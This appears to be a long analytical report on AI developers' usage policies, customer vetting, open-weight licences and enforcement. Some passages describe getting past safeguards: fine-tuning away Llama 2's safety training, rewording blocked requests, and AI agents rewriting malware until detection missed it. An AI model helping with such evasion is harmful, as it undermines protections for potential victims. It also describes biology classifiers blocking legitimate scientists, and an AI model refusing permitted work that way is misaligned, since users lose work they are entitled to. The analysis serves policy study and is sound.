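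Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that are entirely in a person's favour. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full on its own, but may not let it reject the claim or pay only part of it without review. This is sensible because wrong refusals are mostly what harm people, and reviewing every approval would delay payments.

The review is easier to evade. Anthropic requires the reviewer to check the recommendation "meaningfully" but does not define the word. If an employer has Claude rank 500 job applicants, a recruiter could approve the ranking in two minutes and claim to have reviewed it. The requirements also exclude internal summaries that are not the final recommendation. An employer could have Claude summarise the applications and leave the ranking to the recruiter, but an applicant could still lose the job because of a misleading summary.

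Anthropic has added similar conditions for robots and other machines that can injure people. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits on things like speed and force must not depend on the model's output. Meta's licence for Llama 2 simply banned the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Klyman objected that this might stop a robotics company from using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands. Anthropic's approach is better for such a company, which can use the model if it meets the conditions.

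OpenAI has reworded its rule on professional advice. The October 2025 version, which Practice Source quotes, prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Read literally, this might have applied to anyone who asked ChatGPT about a rash. The current rule applies to people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists several other changes, including clearer protections for teenagers and new approval requirements for some customers.

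### A test case: street cameras and the police

Suppose a vendor wants to sell a city police force a system that matches faces from street cameras against a list of wanted people.

Anthropic's policy forbids customers from tracking people by their biometrics without their consent, and it lists facial recognition and monitoring in police investigations as examples. The rule also covers "analysis of previously collected data", so a vendor can't avoid it by searching recordings instead of live video. There is no exception for serious crimes.

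The vendor would probably use specialised software to match the faces and a general-purpose model for other work, such as writing code. Anthropic forbids some of that other work too, because customers may not use Claude to build or improve the surveillance capabilities of a prohibited system. The vendor could presumably still use Claude to write its invoices, since Anthropic says it does not exclude whole industries. Using Claude to make the camera network more reliable would be a harder case, because Anthropic would have to decide whether that improves the network's surveillance capabilities. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree different terms with some government customers.

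OpenAI's wording is just as clear about live cameras. Customers may "never" use its services for real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. The wording is less clear about recordings, because detectives who search last week's video for a robbery suspect are not identifying anyone in real time. OpenAI also bans facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and suspects rarely consent to being in a police database. But the ban might apply only to building such a database, not to searching one the police already have.

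Even if neither ban applied, the vendor would need OpenAI's approval because the work is for law enforcement. OpenAI can also exempt selected partners from "certain restrictions", which the policy does not specify. The word "never" suggests that the ban on live identification is not one of them, but the policy is not explicit about this.

The vendor would have more room to argue under Google's rules. Google's 2024 list of prohibited uses included tracking people without their consent, but a police force could claim that catching a murderer is a substantial benefit to the public. Google would then have to weigh that benefit against the privacy of everyone who walked past the camera.

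The vendor could also look for a model without such rules. In 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba offered Qwen-VL, a model that can interpret images, under a licence that allowed commercial use and had no rules against harmful uses. Such a model might not match faces accurately, but only the law would have stopped the vendor from trying.

### Bans on training rival models

Klyman reports that Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL barred firms with more than 100 million users and prohibited anyone from training other models on Qwen-VL's outputs. The licence thus protected Alibaba from competitors but did not prohibit any harmful use.

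A company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, a practice called distillation. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's study, six explicitly prohibited distillation, and another 16 prohibited customers from using their models to build a competing service, which also rules out distillation by rivals. Klyman argues that such bans concentrate the market.

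OpenAI now justifies its ban on safety grounds. It says that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities "without carrying those safeguards over". This is plausible, because a new model may learn chemistry from OpenAI's answers but does not acquire the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside its own models.

Safety does not explain this ban well, though. OpenAI prohibits customers from using its outputs to train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own, whatever safeguards those models have. The rule therefore forbids a careful competitor from training a model but allows a careless firm to train one for some unrelated purpose. If safety were the main aim, OpenAI could require anyone who trains on its outputs to have adequate safeguards. The ban also covers using OpenAI's models to write training tasks, grade answers or select data for a rival. It makes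 more sense as a normal commercial effort to protect an expensive product.

Anthropic's ban applies to training any AI model without its permission, so it also covers careless firms outside its market. But Anthropic lists the ban under platform abuse, next to rules on stolen payment cards and unauthorised resale, and gives no safety reason for it in the policy. Meta, by contrast, decided in July 2024 to let users train other models on the outputs of Llama 3.1. Klyman thinks it may have done so to gain market share. If so, companies may drop these bans for commercial reasons, as well as adopt them.

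### Who decides what is acceptable

Klyman thinks developers choose their rules largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks, and objects that they have no democratic mandate to decide what to forbid. Large customers can sometimes negotiate looser terms, but individuals have to accept what the company wrote.

Anthropic says it revises its policy in response to customer feedback and new kinds of misuse, and in 2025 it promised to keep working with outside experts, policymakers and civil society. OpenAI says it updates its rules partly to make sure they are not too restrictive. Anthropic relaxed its rules on politics after customers complained, which suggests that customers do have influence. But many of the people a policy protects, such as a voter who receives a targeted letter or a pedestrian filmed by a police camera, are not customers and may not know that anyone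 used the company's model.

Governments could write the rules instead. At least in democracies, they have a better claim than companies to speak for voters and pedestrians, but their rules are not necessarily better. China's government specifies risks that developers must guard against, and as a result Baidu and DeepSeek forbid users to damage the honour of the state. Democracies would probably choose differently, but legislation is slow, while Anthropic could add a section on deceptive campaigns within months of observing them. The case for letting companies act first is reasonable for new kinds of misuse but weaker for long-standing questions such as police use of facial recognition, which legislators have had years to consider.

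Strict rules also disadvantage people with little influence over a company. Klyman gives the example of sex workers, who could reduce the harassment they face by letting a chatbot answer clients, though this would break many policies. Organisations that help drug users stay safe may run into bans on content about illegal drugs. A small charity is unlikely to negotiate an exception, though a large company might.

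Some rules also restrict people who want to test a company's safeguards. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires its permission for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. These rules have a good reason behind them, since the companies often can't tell a researcher's attack from a criminal's. But a researcher who finds a serious flaw without permission risks losing the account needed to demonstrate it. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers that found none with a comprehensive exemption for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately in such cases.

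## Approval before access, resellers and models with public weights

A developer can prevent some misuse by choosing who gets its model. The strictest method is to approve each customer or project in advance. Many developers let other companies sell access and rely on those companies to apply the rules. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that choice, because anyone can download them.

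### OpenAI's review of applications

When OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, a business that built a product on the model needed OpenAI's permission to launch it. According to the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI added "detailed case-by-case requirements" to this review in March 2021, and that November it revised its lists of uses it would almost always approve and uses it disallowed.

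OpenAI gave up the system in two steps. From October 2022, businesses had to submit their applications but could launch without waiting for an answer, as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped asking them to register and said it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. It gave no reason in the changelog, but its customer base was growing and staff had to read every application.

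Review and monitoring catch different problems. A reviewer can reject a harmful product before anyone uses it, but knows only what the applicant has written. Monitoring starts only once people are using the product, but it shows what they do with it.

The text adventure game AI Dungeon showed the limits of review while OpenAI still required it. Players typed what their characters did, and a model wrote what happened next. Its maker, a small Utah company, Latitude, had used GPT-3 with OpenAI's agreement since 2020. Simonite's 2021 Wired article, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, reported that OpenAI discovered some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

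Latitude introduced a filter in April 2021, and its staff began reading private stories that the filter flagged. The filter could react to a phrase like "eight-year-old laptop" by treating the laptop's age as a child's. Players protested about the false alarms and the loss of privacy.

OpenAI could not foresee what thousands of players would write in a game it had approved. It got Latitude to act quickly because the game depended on GPT-3. But it left the moderation to Latitude, a small company, and the mistakes hurt players who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI's power over Latitude was also temporary, since Latitude later moved the game to other developers' models.

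### Vetting for cybersecurity work

AI companies have returned to requiring advance approval for the most dangerous abilities. By May 2025 Anthropic was manually checking whether some users' organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure, then letting those that passed work without the classifiers that block dangerous answers. In April 2026 it launched the Cyber Verification Program for security professionals. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted its security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a website on software security.

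In verification programmes, vetted customers get looser safeguards. Anthropic now sells its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but only vetted users can get Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both are the same underlying model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. At the higher levels, customers can use Claude for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

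| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing code that exploits vulnerabilities | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

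An individual applicant must show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs independent evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or a public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence can show that it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

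Applicants must also attest to their own security controls, such as background checks on staff. Attestation is weaker than inspection, because a careless firm may honestly believe that its controls work. Anthropic partly makes up for this by monitoring approved users, whose data it keeps by default to look for misuse. It also bans some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, at every level.

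The programme therefore combines the two methods that OpenAI used one after the other. It also burdens fewer people than the old application review, because customers with ordinary needs never have to apply. Anthropic expects them to be able to do everyday work, such as reviewing code and patching known flaws, on the general models.

In the October 2026 version of the programme's page, Anthropic listed its reasons for turning applicants down. Some concern the applicant, such as a business outside defensive security or an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm. Others concern who might end up with the ability, so even an honest firm could be turned down. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

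A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the page describes no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. The lack of an outside appeal matters more as the models become essential to the work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a competitive advantage in an industry that used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. If Anthropic approves one testing firm and rejects its rival, that decision may determine which wins the next contract.

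The security researcher Graham Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to the checks that banks run on their customers. A bank learns what a customer normally does, looks for unusual activity and examines risky customers more closely. The comparison is useful, but the law requires banks to make these checks and regulators supervise them, while Anthropic designed its own checks and can change them at will. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic is worried about safety or about liability for attacks that its models make easier.

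The checks can be quick. AppSec Santa gives a first-hand account of being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. This speed helps honest researchers but leaves little time to find out whether an applicant is lying.

An attacker who is denied access to a restricted model may not lose much capability. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, while the general GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Preventing misuse of the general model therefore depends more on its ordinary safeguards than on any lack of ability.

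### Vetting for biology

Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program. If a scientist outside the programme asks Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, a biology question that a classifier flags as risky, the system passes the question to a model that knows less biology and tells the scientist that it has switched. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) points out that a laboratory cannot pay more to avoid this and has to qualify for the programme.

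The first classifiers caught many harmless questions, including ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a correction in August that reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its testing. But Fable 5.1 still switched when asked about subjects such as virology and toxicology, which are everyday work for many scientists. Anthropic does not recommend the model for professional biology research, according to its help pages as quoted by IntuitionLabs.

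In September the programme was an invitation-only trial, so a virologist who needed the stronger model could not apply for it. By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it was inviting life scientists to apply. For at least those two months, the safeguards were in force but legitimate users could not apply for an exemption.

### Services that pass the model on

Verification works poorly if an approved customer can give anyone access to the model. Anthropic therefore limits its cybersecurity programme to a customer's own systems unless it approves other work separately. A security firm can apply to use Claude for clients if its own staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients instruct the model themselves.

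A model-access intermediary passes its customers' requests directly to another company's model. This is a normal business for ordinary models. Some intermediaries give legitimate customers a convenient way to use many developers' models through one account. Others exist mainly to get around prices or restrictions.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries to get its approval. A business does not need approval merely because its app uses an OpenAI model for some feature, so a program that corrects grammar is exempt. A website that offers a blank text box and a choice of ten models probably does need approval. Many chat apps fall between these two examples, and OpenAI will have to decide how much an app must add to the model to no longer count as an intermediary.

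According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved intermediaries must match OpenAI's safeguards, examine suspected misuse, deal with any problems and align their enforcement with that of other services. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) takes the last requirement to mean that a user banned by one intermediary must not be able to continue at another.

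Huxiu also explains why intermediaries weaken protection. A model's trained refusals work no matter who passes the request along, but other safeguards depend on staff who watch for suspicious traffic and investigate accounts. An intermediary may not have such staff, or may not tell OpenAI who its customers are.

Huxiu's main example is b.ai, a service founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. It passed two million users within about half a year. Its customers log in through a blockchain and pay anonymously, so b.ai cannot identify them or easily ban them. Huxiu concludes that b.ai will have to change substantially or stop offering OpenAI's models.

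OpenAI also has a commercial reason for the rule. According to Huxiu, some intermediaries pool large numbers of accounts and sell access for 5% to 30% of the official price. Huxiu also cites an audit in which 45.83% of the tests failed to confirm that an intermediary was supplying the model it advertised, and performance was up to 47.21% below that of the official service.

Huxiu suggests that OpenAI chose approval over a complete ban because intermediaries reach customers it cannot easily serve and can help it spot companies copying its models. Huxiu also thinks approval may protect large, compliant intermediaries such as OpenRouter from smaller competitors. These are a journalist's inferences about OpenAI's motives. Even if they are right, approval can also improve safety, because an intermediary that has to identify its users is harder to use for crime as well as for selling cheap access.

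### From the developer to the end user

Most resale is authorised. Suppose the tutoring company from the first section buys Claude through a cloud provider. Anthropic sets the policy, the cloud provider makes the tutoring company accept it as a condition of access, and the tutoring company writes terms for its pupils.

Customers who use a model through another company can be shown an outdated copy of the developer's rules. The documentation of Databricks, which sells data and AI software, includes a copy of OpenAI's usage policies printed in November 2025. That copy lacks the new rule on intermediaries and the detailed restrictions on training rival models. A customer who relied on it could break the current policy without realising.

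Developers also see less of what users do when they reach a model through another business. If all the pupils' requests arrive through one account, Anthropic may be unable to tell one pupil who asks fifty dangerous questions from fifty pupils who ask one each. The tutoring company can tell them apart, but it probably has nobody trained to recognise an attempt to make a weapon. OpenAI addresses this with a safety identifier, a code that a business attaches to each request to show which user sent it without revealing their name. This helps only if the business assigns the codes honestly and stops banned users from returning under new ones.

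A cloud provider's systems can create another gap. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme normally requires that a person can review automated safety warnings. Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which many companies buy Claude, does not yet support such review. Anthropic has therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations it has already exempted from its data retention rules. Other customers have to use a different route, though they may be just as trustworthy.

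Anthropic is working on a system that would run automated monitoring on data in the customer's own cloud storage. This would suit a bank that must keep control of its records. It would also make Anthropic more dependent on automated warnings, because its staff would not have their own copies of the conversations.

### Regions and unauthorised resale

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) explains that the restriction also covers companies headquartered in an unsupported region and companies controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. A firm registered in Singapore cannot use Claude if a Chinese company owns 60% of it. Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing policy when it updated the rules in November 2026.

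A rule about ownership is harder to apply than one about location, because a visitor's internet connection shows roughly where they are but not who owns their employer. Anthropic also forbids customers to provide access to people in unsupported regions, resell Claude without permission, or run a service that routes other people's requests through consumer subscriptions. These bans give Anthropic grounds to close an account even if it cannot identify everyone behind the account.

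In 2026, Anthropic took action against biology researchers who broke its restrictions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one of them reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. The platform made it harder to know who was asking, and a single biology question can look legitimate.

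The case shows that Anthropic can find some people who evade its regional rules, but not what share of them it finds. The researchers had also disguised the purpose of their work, which may have attracted attention. Someone using the same route to write ordinary software would have been much less noticeable.

Governments can also impose regional limits. US export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's models in 2026, and the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations only after the government approved. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reported that the company was preparing to restore worldwide access to the more guarded Fable 5 after the controls ended. Anthropic could carry out both decisions because it or its partners controlled the computers that ran the models.

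### What a licence can do once the weights are public

A developer could not have withdrawn a model in this way after publishing its weights, because people who run downloaded copies need no account and send the developer no requests. The download does not include the classifiers that ran alongside the developer's own service. Downloaded copies keep the model's trained refusals, but a user can train those away. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

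The developer can still attach a licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models incorporates an acceptable-use policy and requires anyone who redistributes a model to include the licence. If a user breaks the licence, Meta can end it, and the user must then delete the model. Meta cannot check whether the user has done so, and mostly depends on other people to report violations.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) turn the same idea into a standard that any developer can adopt. Researchers designed them to permit free use and modification but ban specified harms, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include the same bans. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion did the same that year. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff et al.,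 2024) counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with these licences by the end of 2023.

The Stable Diffusion licence reserves a right to restrict harmful use "remotely or otherwise", but this right has no practical effect on a computer that never contacts the developer.

There is little sign that developers enforce these bans. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that users often broke AI companies' terms but that no developer had sued for damages or a court order to stop them. The only enforcement they found was account suspension, which doesn't affect a model that has already been downloaded. In 2023 Meta did send copyright notices to get software for downloading its leaked first LLaMA model removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, but it was trying to stop unauthorised distribution rather than harmful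 use.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and against its policy, but the company had no practical way to stop the researchers.

### Would the licences hold up in court?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would enforce many of these terms. A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright does not protect the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and a developer cannot sue for infringement when a user breaks the conditions.

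American copyright law protects works by human authors. People write the training software and choose the data, but an automated process calculates the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the weights are probably not protected. They reach a similar conclusion about most model outputs, which weakens a developer's claim to control how people use them.

A developer could sue for breach of contract instead. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who gets the weights from a friend or an anonymous website may not have agreed to anything. The developer would also have trouble proving a loss. If a fraudster used Llama to deceive pensioners, for example, Meta itself would lose no money. US federal copyright law also sometimes overrides contract claims that assert rights equivalent to copyright. In 2022, an appeals court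 rejected a claim on this ground by the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions.

Other laws offer limited help. The main US law against hacking prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but people who run a model at home use their own. Trade secret law doesn't protect published weights, because they are no longer secret.

The argument is persuasive for American law, but no court has settled it for weights. A developer might argue that its staff made enough creative choices in training to count as authors. It might also do better in another country. British law, for example, has long protected some computer-generated works without a human author. Henderson and Lemley themselves think rules against harmful use have a better chance of being enforced than bans on training competing models.

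The copyright argument also matters much less for hosted models, because Anthropic does not need to own a copyright to close an account. Even for open weights, cautious businesses may respect a doubtful licence. A licence is least likely to influence anonymous criminals and foreign militaries, who are also among those most likely to do serious harm.

Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in this. They argue that strong private terms would let companies suppress research and competition, and that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A law against fraud applies whichever model a fraudster uses and whatever licence he accepted, but the authorities still have to catch him, usually after the harm is done.

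### Removing abilities before release

A developer of an open-weight model has its best chance to prevent misuse before it publishes the weights. It could, for example, leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data so that the model is less skilled at them.

This protection does not depend on a contract, and users cannot remove it by deleting a classifier. They can still train the model further on the missing material, but that takes more skill and effort than downloading the model.

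Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 5 suggests that hacking abilities are also hard to keep out of a model. SecurityWeek reports that the company avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, but the model improved at them anyway as its general abilities grew. It found vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5, though it was considerably worse at writing code to exploit them. Finding a flaw requires much the same understanding of software as fixing one, and customers want a model that can fix flaws.

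Anthropic could add classifiers to Opus 5 to block penetration testing and exploit writing, and it can tighten them if they prove too weak. The developer of an open-weight model can do the same on its own service, but not on the copies that people have downloaded. If those copies turn out to be too dangerous, the developer can only make its next model safer.

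## How companies detect violations and punish accounts

A developer that hosts its own model can check requests as they arrive and act against accounts that break its rules. It has to automate most of this work, since its staff could read only a small fraction of the conversations. Automated detectors make mistakes, and when violations are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people. Companies use further checks, human review and appeals to correct these mistakes, but they publish too little for outsiders to judge how often they succeed.

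### From a request to a ban

If someone asks Claude for a program that steals saved passwords from other people's browsers and Claude does not refuse, a classifier may block the answer in real time. This protects potential victims without anyone having to decide who the user is or what they intended.

The classifier may also flag the conversation for further attention. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's software looks for violations and users report others.

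The company can then look at the rest of the account. A single request for password-stealing code might come from a curious student, but thirty requests in a week, together with a list of a bank's employees, are much more suspicious. Anthropic also forbids users from spreading malicious work across several accounts to avoid detection, which gives its investigators a reason to look for links between accounts.

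In a difficult case, a human reviewer reads the flagged material and decides whether the user broke the rules. The reviewer may notice, for example, that the user had a contract to test the bank's security. Many accounts never get a human review. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, so software must have made most of the decisions.

Anthropic can choose any penalty from a warning to closing the account, and it does not have to warn the user first. It also prohibits people from getting around a ban by opening a new account or using a friend's.

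An innocent user therefore has to appeal. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the user logs in with the banned account and fills out a form, and the company replies "as soon as we can". The Safeguards team investigates the appeal and also designs the detection systems, so a user who thinks the team misunderstood their work has to persuade that same team that it was wrong.

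### Why a blocked answer is not a violation

A real-time safeguard has to work with little information, before the answer reaches the user. Its designers can tolerate many false alarms, because a needless block usually delays the user by a few minutes, while a missed violation could help somebody build a weapon. A needless ban harms the user much more than a needless block, so a company should want better evidence before it closes an account.

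Anthropic wrote in its previous policy that it might block or modify answers "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", as Rijo points out, which implied that a blocked user had broken a rule. In the current version, Anthropic states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". This is fairer to people such as virologists, whose everyday questions can trigger the biology classifiers.

The words "by itself" mean Anthropic can still treat blocks as part of the evidence. A user who rewords the same request twenty times until an answer gets through gives a reviewer more reason for concern than one who changes the subject after a block.

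### From "learn" to "suspect"

Anthropic also lowered the standard for acting against an account. Under the September 2025 policy, it could penalise customers "if we learn that you have violated" the rules. Since 12 November 2026 it can do so "if we suspect that you may have violated" them. The old wording implied that a violation had to have occurred, since one can only learn what is true. Anthropic can now act on a mistaken suspicion, and the policy does not require the suspicion to be reasonable.

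The change probably matters more for disputes over bans than for the number of bans. A customer banned under the old policy could complain that Anthropic had never established a violation, and that complaint is much weaker under the new one. But all 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 came under the old wording, and Anthropic can hardly have established a violation in each case. The new wording therefore describes automated enforcement more accurately.

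Anthropic added warnings and limits to the policy's list of penalties at the same time. An earlier version of the policy, which applied if the company "discovered" a violation, had already mentioned warnings, and Anthropic's transparency page listed them in 2025. Suspicion is a reasonable basis for a warning but a less reasonable one for permanently cutting off a business, and the policy does not require stronger evidence for the harsher penalties.

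### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier's results depend heavily on how common violations are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations with a model break a particular rule, and that a classifier catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless conversations.

The classifier therefore flags 90 real violations. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, or about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

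The company then carries out a second review, which keeps 95% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real violations | Harmless conversations | Share that are real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

If the company banned everyone still flagged after both checks, more than half of the banned users would be innocent, assuming each conversation came from a different person. The company would also have missed about 14 violations. Both checks were very accurate by ordinary standards, but harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produced more false flags than true ones.

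Bayes' theorem gives the share of flags that are correct as *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of conversations that break the rule, *c* is the share of violations that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. In the example, *p* is 0.00001, *c* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001, so 0.9% of flags are correct.

If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations broke the rule instead of 100, the same two checks would leave about 8,550 real violations and still only 100 harmless conversations. Almost 99% of the bans would then be correct. A company can therefore automate bans more safely for common violations, such as mass creation of accounts, than for rare ones, such as planning a biological attack.

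If a person spent five minutes on each of the 10,090 flagged conversations, the second review would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks for one full-time employee. A company can reduce this work by setting the classifier to flag fewer conversations, but it will then miss more violations.

Looking at an account's history can help companies avoid punishing innocent users. If each harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, an innocent user with 100 conversations has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one flag, but only about a 0.015% chance of getting three or more. A company that waits for three flags before acting would spare nearly all of these users.

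This calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but for many people they are not. A toxicologist asks about poisons every day, so a classifier that misreads one of her questions will probably misread others. Counting flags protects people who occasionally ask something odd, but it does little for specialists, who need either a reviewer who understands their work or a place in a verification programme.

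### What the ban figures can and cannot show

Anthropic has published the number of accounts banned, appeals received, and appeals granted for each half-year since the second half of 2024.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
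| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the latest period as in the one before. It may have gained users, faced more misuse or become better at detecting it. It may also have caught a few operators who created huge numbers of accounts automatically. The company does not break the total down by reason, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

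The total counts banned accounts, so it doesn't measure how many people are dangerous. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or because someone created them in a country where it does not offer Claude. A person who opens ten accounts from such a country could add ten bans to the total without asking Claude for anything harmful.

Outsiders cannot work out what share of accounts Anthropic bans without knowing how many accounts there are. They also cannot tell whether the company catches most violators or very few, because it publishes no estimate of the violations it misses. A rise in bans could mean that Claude has become safer or that more people are misusing it.

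The 42,000 overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in the period, but the rate of wrongful bans may be higher, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Many of the users who did not appeal had presumably broken the rules. Others may not have thought a free account worth the trouble, or may not have expected anyone to listen.

The 11% success rate for appeals is probably higher than the rate of mistakes among bans that nobody appealed, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. We therefore can't apply it to all 11.4 million bans, which would imply 1.2 million mistakes. The true number could be anywhere in a wide range. Anthropic could narrow that range by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, and publishing the share they found to be mistaken.

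The success rate more than tripled in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to admit them. The published numbers are consistent with both explanations, which reflect very differently on the company.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

Anthropic publishes more detail about child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. In 12,614 of them, Anthropic's software matched a file's hash, a digital fingerprint, to that of a known abuse image. Classifiers found suspected new material in another 2,018. A further 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child.

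Hash matching rarely flags innocent files, since they are very unlikely to have the same fingerprint as a known image. But it misses new material, including most of what an AI model might generate. Classifiers can detect that material, but they make more mistakes.

The number of reports does not measure how many children Anthropic has helped or how many offenders use Claude. One person may account for many reports. The detection methods Anthropic describes apply to files uploaded to its own services, so the figures may reveal little about people who use Claude through another company. Anthropic does not publish how many reports turned out to be wrong, and it may not always find out. Companies also report some users to the police over threats of violence, a practice that became widely known during the debate after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

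### Cases from the threat reports

Companies reveal more about individual investigations than about their overall results. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse, published the account about two months later.

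Similar automated attacks continued after the operation ended. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen them from every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and free software could reproduce much of the method. Closing a group's accounts does not stop others from copying its methods, possibly with a different developer's model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls it Anthropic's most detailed account of misuse so far. The cases have links to countries including China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, and range from state surveillance to work on conventional weapons.

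In one case, a group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage used AI at every stage of its attacks. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations. The group mainly targeted Ukrainian and other European governments, diplomats and drone manufacturers. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer recognised it. The group also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

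Anthropic reports that it disrupted the group's activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities and other companies. It does not explain how it noticed the group or how long the group had been using Claude. The company has a good reason to keep its detection methods secret, because attackers would use the information to avoid detection, but it is less clear how knowing how long the misuse lasted would help them.

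Anthropic reported that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays, used a stolen API key for about three weeks. They had stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account, from companies that supplied software to their targets. During those three weeks, they broke into a French retail chain, continued their attack on a non-profit organisation and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

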